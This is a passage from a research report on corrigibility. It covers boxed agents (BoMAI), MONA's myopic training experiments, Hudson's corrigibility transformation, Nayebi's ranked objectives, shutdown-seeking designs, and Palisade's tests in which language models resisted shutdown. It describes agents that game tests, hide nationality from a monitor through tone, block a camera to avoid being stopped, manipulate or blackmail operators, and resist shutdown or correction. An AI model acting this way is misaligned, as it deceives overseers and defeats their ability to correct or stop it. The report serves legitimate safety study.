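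Unfortunately, δ depends on what the escaping bits can bring about, not on how many escape. If someone outside had agreed to break in at a signal and type the maximum reward for every remaining step, a single bit could put δ close to 1, while a million bits that nobody was listening for would leave it at 0. The limit also has to hold for the best plan BoMAI can find, so watching the room in ordinary use wouldn't reveal δ. A more capable agent may find a better use for the vibrations that get through the support, even though it can't make the support carry more of them.

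One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* didn't trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligent AI. The commenter thought the real protection was that BoMAI would have no need to try anything harder if it could easily manipulate the operator into giving it full reward. On this view, choosing an operator who was difficult to manipulate would make other routes more attractive, such as using the computer's circuits to affect its surroundings. Cohen disagreed, arguing that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals outside the room, which is true "if and only if the box is secure". He accepted that the design was not safe if the commenter was right about the door.

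The commenter has a point about what happens when the room is only nearly secure. Suppose an escape plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting BoMAI the maximum total of 100. If BoMAI already expects 99 from a generous operator, the plan is worth at most 0.001 to it. If it expects only 20 from a strict operator, the plan is worth up to 0.08, or 80 times as much. But BoMAI would learn little from a generous operator about which answers were good, which defeats much of the purpose.

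### What BoMAI could still do to its operator

Even if the room were perfect and every other assumption held, BoMAI would not be fully corrigible, because it would have a reason to manipulate the operator, who sets its rewards. Dai objected to the word "benign" because of this incentive. Cohen answered that the word meant only having no instrumental goals in the outside world, and that there was no guarantee about what would happen to the operator. The published title uses "unambitious" instead.

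Dai also worried about side effects, such as an operator leaving the room convinced of an extremely persuasive but bad idea and spreading it, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause this. Cohen compared the risk to the possibility that the first nuclear reactions, which produced unprecedented temperatures, would set the atmosphere on fire. In Cohen's view, people were right to check for this, but nothing was trying to make it happen. Cohen thought designers could respond to any manipulation they discovered by changing the setup, for example by adding a second person who watched the first and could end the episode. Dai replied that repeatedly blocking one form of manipulation and trying again would make designers more likely to eventually hit on a catastrophic one, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

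Some tasks don't need an operator. Cohen suggests that a machine could read BoMAI's text as a recipe for a protein, make the protein, and base the reward on how it behaves. This would remove the person whom BoMAI could manipulate, but the equipment would become part of the room and need to be sealed too.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can affect the outside only through what the operator does after leaving, and the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing.

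Dai and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different problem with the early draft. A world-model might contain simulated intelligent beings who predicted BoMAI's observations accurately until it relied on them, then fed it false predictions to make it do harm. Cohen argued that such a model would be slower than one that made the same predictions honestly. But he still saw about a one in five chance that models like this would dominate at some point, which he considered very high, and he later replaced the formula for the starting probabilities. Such beings would presumably take up extra memory too, so the published version might give models containing them a lower starting probability, but Theorem 5 rules them out only in the long run.

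### Training on one step at a time

BoMAI's goal is local because of where the agent works. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how far ahead training makes an agent look. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to take a step now because it will pay off ten steps later. With MONA, training counts only the immediate reward for each action.

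An agent trained in this way would normally be bad at long tasks. To make up for this, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later and adds this judgement to the reward. If *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ.

It can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. A step that prepares for a trick the overseer wouldn't recognise earns no extra reward, even if the trick would work.

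Theorem 3.1 applies the path test to this design. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the next state, every later state and all future rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, because later states and rewards have no path to what it is maximising. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the recommender in the first section of this report, which earned its reward from a fixed model of the user's tastes, is a special case of this design with the environment's own reward removed.

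A MONA agent that is shut down after its current step loses nothing that training taught it to pursue. But it still has a reason to influence the overseer's approval, and a single step could be long enough for it to disable an off switch. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps shorter than the time an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous, but say it is uncertain how short that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

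Farquhar and colleagues also stress that MONA removes an incentive during training but doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since an agent may learn goals that extend beyond what training rewards.

### The MONA experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem, so the agent could cheat by writing tests that were correct but far too easy. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on 649 problems, with ten random seeds for each method and the same rewards for both. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because without that prompt it was already too good at these problems to improve.

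After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it repeated the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It received a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised an application, then decided whether to accept it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's finances matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4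 (0.7 − 0.3).

The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher with almost no penalty from the monitor. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively and to use that tone in its decision. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. In one run, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

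The third experiment is the closest to a test of resistance to correction, although Farquhar and colleagues present it as a case of sensor tampering. An agent in a small grid gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going in. The agent can avoid being stopped by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

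Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the step penalty totals at most 0.5 and a second box is always worth the extra time. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box and let the episode end. When Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA training to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, it stopped blocking the camera.

In a fourth environment, two agents could cheat by coordinating their bids in a series of auctions. The ordinarily trained agents tried this but didn't settle on it, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always teach agents to cheat, even when cheating earns more reward.

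In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most bad behaviour. They expected the method to matter for much more capable agents, whose plans people might not understand. Its drawback is that a MONA agent won't learn a brilliant strategy whose value the overseer can't see.

### Thin paths and short horizons

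The most informative result for nearly local goals comes from a change to the loan experiment. The overseer's approval is supposed to depend on how good an action looks, not on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing that approval with a score for the decision a fixed copy of the model made when given the summary. The agent still optimised only one step and had no future self to cooperate with, but its reward now depended on what happened after its action. It learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would take nationality into account, and the cheating returned.

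This kind of leak could be hard to notice. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful an action will be. Traders might spot the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without saying why. The overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick.

A designer can also weaken MONA deliberately by letting the agent look *M* steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this cutoff with discounting, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away still has a weight of about 0.005, which is a small value leak. Rewards beyond the cutoff have no direct weight, but when *M* is greater than 1 they can still have an indirect effect by influencing how the agent will act later within those *M* steps.

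In the camera experiment, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions as its horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent began doing it only at longer horizons. Across many situations, the danger therefore rose roughly gradually with the horizon, although in any one of them the agent either blocked the camera or didn't.

But Farquhar and colleagues also show that there is no general rule. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps is much worse on the third. An agent might also stumble on the first part of a long trick because that part earns reward soon too. They think this is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such tricks, which seems right, but these cases mean that shortening the horizon doesn't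 reduce the risk by a predictable amount.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a related design, a short-horizon planner, that deals with thin paths differently. The planner chooses its action in an imagined world that ends after a set number of steps, then takes the same action in the real world. Nothing after the cutoff can affect its choice, however large, but a shutdown before the cutoff still can.

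*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method in which designers mark some parts of the world, such as a user's opinions, as "delicate" and train the agent only on the effects its actions have by other routes. If the off switch were marked as delicate, the agent would have no incentive to influence it, whether the link was strong or weak. But designers can only mark a link they know about, and they need a good enough causal model to remove its effect. They might easily miss a link like the memory cell in BoMAI's computer.

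The path test can't distinguish a weak influence from a strong one, but the counterfactual definition behind it could be extended to do so. Designers could calculate how much the agent's expected utility would change if one event responded to a different action, then compare that change with what the agent would lose by resisting. This would give them a margin for each link in the diagram. They would need the actual probabilities and payoffs, including those for plans the agent has never tried, which are also the cases where BoMAI's two models of its reward disagree.

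## Can a built-in preference for accepting correction outweigh a weak link?

Designers who can't remove a leak could try to outweigh it by making the agent value accepting correction. In the running example, an agent with a value leak of ε = 0.001 stood to gain 0.01 by resisting if it was certain to succeed. A bonus of 0.02 for accepting correction would outweigh that gain even if resisting took no effort. Greater capability makes resistance easier and less risky, but it doesn't shrink a bonus that the agent loses whenever it resists. So a bonus could be a more durable safeguard than the difficulty of resisting.

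### How large the bonus has to be

To set the bonus, designers need an upper limit on what the leak could be worth to the agent. For a value leak that limit is ε × *G*, so they need to bound both quantities. This is hard because a leak may be too small to show up in tests, and no bonus is large enough if the agent places unlimited value on outside events. A dependence leak is easier to bound, since the most the agent can lose is everything it could achieve inside its domain. If that is worth 1, a bonus just above 1 outweighs the loss, regardless of the agent's skill or the chance of an interruption.

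But a bonus that large brings back the balancing problem that Soares and colleagues identified. The agent has a reason to provoke an interruption if the bonus is above 1 and to prevent one if it is below 1.

The designers could instead give the agent the bonus for being willing to accept correction, whether or not anyone asks for it. The agent would then gain nothing by provoking a request. But it would still lose its work if a request came, so it would have a reason to prevent one, for example by hiding its mistakes.

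### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to remove both incentives from almost any goal. The paper's running example is an agent that walks across a grid to a target. On the way it has to cross a tile that usually triggers a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables such requests.

Suppose reaching the target directly is worth 10 to the agent, the delay from the detour reduces this to 8, and the tile triggers a request nine times out of ten. If the agent goes straight there and accepts shutdown, its expected value is only 1. An agent with this goal goes straight there and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid it to refuse, it presses the button.

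Hudson begins by letting the agent refuse requests at no cost. This seems perverse, but it means that the agent no longer needs the detour, because refusing achieves the same thing for free. The transformation then changes the goal in three steps:

1. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent counts only the reward for its current action and nothing that comes later.
2. Make that reward equal to the total return the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused correction. The agent gets this reward whether or not it really refuses.
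3. Add a bonus, δ, if the agent chooses the version of the action that accepts correction.

With δ = 1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button, accept | 8 | 9 |

The agent now prefers to go straight to the target and accept shutdown. The ranking would be the same if δ were 0.001, because the bonus only has to break the tie between accepting and refusing. The agent would have lost 9 under its original goal, but Step 2 removed that loss from the comparison.

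The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, so it gains nothing by provoking one. A much larger bonus would do no harm, because it adds the same amount to every route. Designers who suspected a value leak would therefore need only a very rough estimate of its size. Setting δ to 1,000, for example, would outweigh any leak worth less than 1,000 when the agent chooses between accepting and refusing.

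Hudson proves that, until the first request, the transformed agent does as well on its original goal as an untransformed agent would. The transformed agent also lets people interrupt an action partway through, because it receives its reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out.

### What the bonus doesn't cover

The agent in the table would also get the bonus if it pressed the button and then declared itself willing to accept requests that could no longer arrive. Only the detour deters it, by reducing the value of reaching the target from 10 to 8. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates if it loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to ensure that interfering with the update system always loses the agent some value. If a more capable agent could disable requests while losing only 0.001, a value leak worth 0.01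 would be enough to make it do so. Raising δ would not help, because the agent would receive it either way.

The transformation also protects only the channels that the designers have designated for correction. In the experiments, agents were supposed to disable a second shutdown tile that wasn't one of these channels. An agent might likewise resist being unplugged in an emergency, unless the designers had designated unplugging as a channel for correction.

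An agent could also get around its goal by building another agent that lacks the goal. Hudson adds a penalty for creating such agents. This penalty does have to outweigh what the agent could gain, so it is set larger than the whole range of returns the agent could expect. Designers therefore need to know that range, and they also need to recognise the actions that create such agents. The proof takes a list of these actions as given, and Hudson suggests approximating it for now with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

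The proofs assume that the discount factor is exactly zero. If training leaves it at some small value *g*, the agent cares a little about the rewards it would miss after a shutdown. Suppose each step's predicted return is *V*, someone is about to send a request, and no more will come if the agent refuses this one. It then accepts only if

δ > *gV* / (1 − 2*g*).

With *V* = 10 and a small leak into the future (*g* = 0.01), a bonus of about 0.1 is enough. With *g* = 0.4, the bonus has to be more than 20. Once *g* reaches 0.5, no bonus is large enough, because a larger δ also increases the later bonuses that the agent would miss.

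### The gridworld results

Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods on a grid like the one in the example. Reaching the target earned a reward of 32, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The official tile sent a request 90% of the time. All the agents first practised good routes while refusing shutdown, then learned from their own attempts.

Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs when the unofficial tile was on and 92% when it was off, which is about how often a request arrived. Ordinary agents accepted in 6% and 8%. Agents that received a reward of 2 for shutting down accepted no more often than ordinary agents, as expected when the target is worth so much more. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button that disabled official requests in roughly 63% and 80% of runs.

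The most surprising result came from a shutdown reward of 128, four times the value of the target. Agents accepted shutdown in only 9% of runs, and went on to the target if no request came. By calculation, the reward was more than large enough to make them accept, and should even have made them step back onto the tile until a request came. They had begun by refusing, so they probably didn't receive the reward often enough to learn from it. A bonus that is large enough by the designers' calculations can therefore have little effect on what the agent learns to do.

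In a second experiment, agents earned a reward of 1 for each fruit they collected. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to replace the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Agents offered a reward of 64 for accepting the update did so in 96% of test environments where fruit was plentiful but only 74% where it was scarce. Agents with the transformed goal accepted in 98% and 95%. Hudson attributes the difference to how rarely the agents encountered the large reward, which made it hard to learn from. The large reward also distorted the agents' work, since they often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one.

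These experiments show that small neural networks can learn the transformed goal, but they don't include an agent that can search for a way to block requests at no loss to itself. Hudson also described the transformed goal in prompts to language models. This made the models much less likely to disable a monitor, but results from prompting don't show what training would produce.

### Nayebi's ranking of objectives

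Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach, which is to rank correction above the task. It starts from a proof that a single stream of rewards can't make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. These environments contain three things:

- an off action, after which the reward is zero forever;
- a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward;
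- catastrophic states that people would hate but that still give the agent a positive reward.

An agent that maximises its total discounted reward resists shutdown whenever it expects more than zero reward from continuing. It also tampers whenever it can. If the largest ordinary reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and tampering yields 2.1 per step, the reward from tampering totals 21, while anything else totals at most 10. Nayebi also shows that if the agent can reach a valuable resource only by going through a catastrophe, it will take that route. The result concerns the whole class of environments, so a particular reward could still work in a particular environment.

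Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five objectives, listed here from most to least important:

1. *Deference*: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. *Switch access*: leave the off switch as usable as it was.
3. *Truthfulness*: make only true statements.
4. *Caution*: avoid actions that change what other goals could achieve, and irreversible ones in particular.
5. *Task reward*: do the job, for a reward between −*B* and *B*.

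The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five. Call the weights α₁ to α₅, in descending order, and let *c* be the smallest penalty that the caution objective ever gives for a harmful action. The weights have to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅,

α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅.

If *B* is 1 and *c* is 0.1, weights of 72, 50, 41, 40 and 1 would be enough. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, never lies, causes as little disruption as possible and pursues the task only within those limits. No task reward is large enough to change this, so a leak that only makes the task more attractive is harmless as long as the total stays below *B*.

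Designers therefore need to know two numbers, the most that the task could be worth and the smallest penalty for interference. The second is harder to establish. If a subtle way of weakening oversight carried a penalty of only 0.001, α₄ would have to be more than 2,000 instead of 20. In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to a minimum size, or ignoring penalties below a threshold. Rounding up would make the agent treat trivial side effects as serious, while a threshold would let it interfere slightly without penalty.

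The agent can also still influence the person who approves its actions. Once it has met the higher objectives, it picks the permitted message that leads to the best result for the task, taking into account how the message affects the person's decision. It can't lie, but it may still have a reason to choose the truths most likely to win approval. Nayebi expects the caution objective to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes, but it can do this only if it detects them.

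It is also unclear whether having five objectives avoids the impossibility result, because a weighted sum of five numbers is still one number. Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid it, and they do stop the task from outweighing deference. But if the agent could replace the whole sum with something more than twice as large, the original argument would seem to apply again. The later version adds a penalty for changing the agent's objectives, but a penalty inside the sum can't outweigh a replacement larger than anything the sum could provide.

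A strict ranking would avoid the need for weights, since the agent would consult a lower objective only to break ties in the higher ones. But it would make the agent very sensitive to errors in judging the top objective. If the agent overestimated by a millionth how deferential some form of resistance was, no amount of honesty or caution in the alternatives could offset the error.

### Does the ranking survive approximation?

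Nayebi claims that the guarantee holds approximately when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly and plans imperfectly. For a single decision, the probability that it acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or causes avoidable disruption is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (*e*ₚ + 4*e*ₘ).

Here *e*ₘ is the error in the learned objectives, and *e*ₚ is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The three Δs measure by how much the weights satisfy the inequalities. For the weights above they are 20, 40 and 2, so if both errors are 0.002, the probability of a failure is at most about 0.6%. If the errors were ten times smaller, this limit would be ten times smaller. This is one of the few formal results in which nearly meeting the conditions gives nearly the full benefit.

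However, the theorem requires the errors to be small in every possible history, because it assumes that *e*ₘ is the largest error in any of them. The abstract refers instead to mean-squared error, which is an average. Suppose the learned deference score is right except in one history in a billion, where it is +1 instead of −1. With a weight of 72, that is an error of 144. The mean-squared error is only about 0.00002, but the theorem's limit on the probability of failure is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A capable agent might also seek out such a history, because it would score highly on the agent's learned objectives.

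The assumption about planning is even stronger. It requires the agent to score within *e*ₚ of the best possible on the *true* objectives. Each action without approval lowers that score by at least 20, so assuming a nearly perfect score already implies that the agent rarely acts without approval. The theorem shows that a nearly perfect score implies a low failure rate, but not that training would produce an agent that scores so well. An agent whose leak led it to resist correction would violate the assumption.

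Over many steps the conditions become tighter still. By deferring now, the agent might miss rewards later, so each Δ has to exceed

2*B*ₘₐₓ × γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and *B*ₘₐₓ is the sum of the first four weights plus *B*α₅. In the appendix, Nayebi says that designers can arrange this by increasing the weights if γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 for one of the margins, and by capping the rewards otherwise.

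Even those limits seem too generous. Δ₃ is always less than α₄, and *B*ₘₐₓ is always more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. For the weights used here, it must be below about 0.005. Capping the rewards may not help, because a cap would reduce what the agent gains by deferring now as well as what it might gain later.

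An agent with a discount factor below 1/9 is already nearly myopic, so the ranking seems to require a goal that is nearly local in time rather than replace a local goal.

The upper bound on the probability of failure also rises quickly with the number of steps. If γ is 0.1, the bound is over a billion times higher for ten steps than for one, because the agent gives the tenth step a billionth of the weight of the first and so loses almost nothing by misbehaving then. The theorem no longer rules out such misbehavior, though the agent might still behave well. Nayebi says in the later version that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

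### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley proposes a way to avoid comparing shutdown with survival. If a possible life is everything an agent does before shutdown, the agent should have ordinary preferences between lives of the same length but no preference between lives of different lengths, meaning that it picks between them at random. With some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each length.

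Suppose an agent will achieve 2 if it has a short life and 10 if it has a long one, and each is equally likely. It could block its off switch, which would reduce the probability of a short life to 10% but also reduce what it achieves by 1 in either case. An ordinary agent expects to achieve 6 if it leaves the switch alone and 8.2 if it blocks it, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent only compares lives of the same length. Blocking the switch reduces what it achieves in both a short life and a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

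This differs from ordinary indifference. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, making the long one slightly better, as a tiny value leak would, gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, however much better the long life became. So a leak that makes it care slightly about the outside world gives it no reason to extend its life, as long as the rule about lengths holds exactly.

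Training might instill the rule only approximately. A small violation can be modelled as the agent giving weight *h* to the ordinary calculation and 1 − *h* to Thornley's. In the example, the agent blocks the switch only if *h* is more than about 0.31, so a small violation doesn't change its choice. But if blocking the switch reduced what it achieved by only 0.001, the threshold would fall to about 0.0003. If blocking the switch took nothing away, any violation in favour of longer lives would be enough to make the agent block it. The proposal protects against leaks in what the agent values, but it can still fail if the agent follows the rule imperfectly and loses little by resisting.

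Hudson raises a different objection, that such an agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose a command has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Because the agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time, it gives as much thought to the case where the command fails and it keeps running for a long time as it did before anyone sent the command. It might spend its last minutes preparing for work it will almost certainly never do, or trying to protect that work from the people who sent the command.

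The proposal also concerns shutdown and doesn't automatically extend to other kinds of correction. If retraining doesn't change how long the agent runs, its lives with and without retraining are of equal length, and it can prefer the one in which it keeps its goal. The designers could count retraining as the end of a life, but the agent would have to learn to count it that way too.

### Goals that make shutdown attractive

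Another option is to make shutdown the agent's only final goal, as Goldstein and Robinson propose in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. Developers would get useful work from such an agent by blocking its shutdown until it completed a task. For example, they might keep the off button in a safe and open the safe once the agent had done its job.

An agent whose main goal is to shut down has the reverse of the usual incentive to stay on. If a leak made it value staying on, it would resist shutdown only if it wanted that more than its main goal. It also has less reason to take endless precautions, because it can't keep checking that it succeeded once it has shut down. It might want to disempower people first so that they couldn't interfere, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that it would usually do better to press the shutdown button at once than to start a fight it could lose.

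The details of the goal matter, because an agent that seeks only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think this is especially likely if it has a secondary goal, such as making paperclips, that it could return to later.

The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that if the manipulation works, the agent merely shuts down and its developers can start again. They call the loss of useful work a "safety tax", which might tempt some firms to build agents without this goal. The reply seems inadequate because the manipulation could cause harm before the shutdown. For an agent that can't open the safe, the fastest way to get people to open it might be to do something that frightens them.

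Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to make the harmless route to shutdown the easiest one. The agent's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It works inside two nested sandboxes, with an off button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is just weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could escape it. An agent too weak to reach the button helps instead, while a stronger one presses it and has no need to influence anyone outside.

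Even so, Conitzer warns that the agent might choose a destructive way to shut down, waste effort looking for a way out, or delay pressing the button while it does other things. A weak leak could matter most when the agent can delay. If waiting an hour makes shutdown no less certain, the agent's primary goal gives it no reason to prefer now or later, and any slight preference for finishing its other work will be enough to make it wait. Conitzer gives the example of a model whose earlier training taught it to complete every objective it receives, so it postpones shutdown until it has done its secondary task as well as possible, perhaps making major changes to the world on the way. Designers could make the agent prefer a quick shutdown, but that preference would have to outweigh everything the agent could achieve by waiting.

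Wanting to be shut down differs from accepting correction in general, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their agents may not be especially corrigible. If engineers tried to retrain such an agent to do its work without seeking shutdown, they would be removing its only goal, so it would have the usual reason to resist.

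## Do trained AI systems behave as if their goals were local?

Developers train a language model by rewarding its performance on tasks, not by writing a goal into it, so they have to infer its goals from its behaviour. The training tasks usually have a clear end, such as an answer to a maths problem or a working program. If bounded tasks produced bounded goals, ordinary training would already give models something close to a local goal.

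### Does training on short tasks produce short-term goals?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how a model might come to care about what happens after a training episode ends. One reason to expect this is that goals don't have time limits by default. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It may learn to want the problem solved, and it could still want that after the five minutes are up.

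The main reason to expect short-term goals is that training penalises long-term ones whenever they reduce the reward for the episode. If a model had five minutes to solve a problem and spent them writing a letter that urged the world to solve it within a century, it would get no reward, and training would make such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a model that collects gold coins a choice between a few coins now and more after the episode, and penalising it for waiting.

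Carlsmith warns that this works best before a model understands that it is in training. A model that wants coins over all time, and knows that developers will change its goal if it waits, might take the few coins now. It would then behave exactly like a model with a local goal, but in order to avoid correction.

It is also unclear what an episode would mean to a model. Developers may measure it in clock time, while the model may measure it in words produced or simulation steps remaining. A model that learned to finish its work within 100 clicks could in principle wait months between clicks. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes it more likely that learned goals will extend past the episode. But a goal can be short-term without mentioning time. For example, a model whose only goal is to give an honest answer has no goal for what happens as a result of that answer.

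Training might lengthen a goal's horizon. Suppose a model's curiosity about the current episode sometimes distracts it from its task. If that curiosity extended into the future, the model would have a reason to do well in training so it could satisfy its curiosity later, and its reward would rise. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and slightly more far-sighted curiosity might not raise the reward. Carlsmith compares this to adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family to make him care about the distant future. He is sceptical that tiny adjustments would work, but doesn't rule it out, because people are bad at judging what a long series of small improvements can achieve.

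A more pessimistic view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work, is that it is hard to separate thinking about distant outcomes from caring about them. The argument is that the skills an agent uses to get around an obstacle work whether the obstacle is a minute or a decade away, so most programs that think well about the long term will also have long-term aims. Defining a myopic agent as one without such aims doesn't explain how to build it.

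The usual objection is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable agent could prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute's time. Defenders of the MIRI view accept that such an agent is possible but think that training would rarely find it. That claim depends on how common different kinds of program are, and nobody has a way to count them. Carlsmith also expects more danger from training on long tasks, which narrows the disagreement. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat superhuman model, trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks, would be performing well in substantial part to gain power later.

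### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

Developers can be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith uses "incentivized episode" for the period over which training rewards the effects of an action, which may be longer than what developers call an episode.

Krueger and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in their work on hidden incentives, which a training process creates unintentionally. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating slightly reduces reward in the current episode but greatly increases it in the next. The training method, a simple form of Q-learning, ignored all reward after the current episode, so the agent should have learned to defect. In the results for five agents that Carlsmith reprints, three learned to defect, but two learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time.

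Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that this kind of Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward from each action, without separating good episodes from bad ones. Suppose that after the agent has cooperated, the reward is 10 for cooperating again and 11 for defecting. After it has defected, the reward is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting again. In both cases, defecting yields 1 more. But if the agent happens to repeat its last choice 90% of the time, most of its cooperation follows cooperation, and the average reward for cooperating is 9. Most of its defections follow defections, so the average reward for defecting is only 2. The agent therefore keeps cooperating, because cooperation has the higher average.

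Krueger and colleagues also found that training many agents and keeping the most successful can select for cooperation. Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft. If developers keep the agent that does best in the last game, they favour any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to win the last one. He expects that in many cases this kind of selection will be weaker than the direct effect of training.

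An agent that consists of two running averages does not plan for the next episode. Its behaviour reaches beyond the episode only because of how training works, so checking the written reward for leaks would not have revealed the problem. MONA's loan experiment found a related leak with a language model, whose cheating returned once the reward depended on what happened after its action.

### The shutdown experiments

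Schlatter and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested resistance to shutdown directly. They gave thirteen leading language models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

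Instructions made a large difference. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its resistance to 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the experiment, but in both, instructions mostly reduced resistance and Grok 4 was the hardest model to influence.

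A short list of maths problems seems like a good subject for a local goal, but the shutdown came before the models had finished it. At least three explanations therefore fit the result:

- A model might value something beyond the problems, such as its own survival (a value leak).
- It might value only solving the problems, which it can't do once it has shut down (a dependence leak).
- It might believe that its instructions require it to get past the shutdown and finish (a misread instruction).

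Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* favours the third explanation. A team there studied the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's setup and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team told the model that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, because one more sentence in a prompt shouldn't remove such a drive. It is weaker evidence against a dependence leak, because a language model takes much of its goal from its prompt. Telling the model that shutdown comes first may change that goal as well as clear up a misunderstanding. Live Science reports that Schlatter and colleagues think neither survival behaviour nor ambiguity can be the whole explanation.

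In another version that Thorstad describes, the DeepMind team told three leading models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. The resistance disappeared again. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more once it knew that the shutdown was permanent. But a model that cared only about getting the problems solved might have expected its replacement to solve them, so this version doesn't settle the question either. A more informative test would keep the original instructions and delay the shutdown until after the last problem. A model with only a dependence leak would then have no reason to resist, but one that valued its survival still would.

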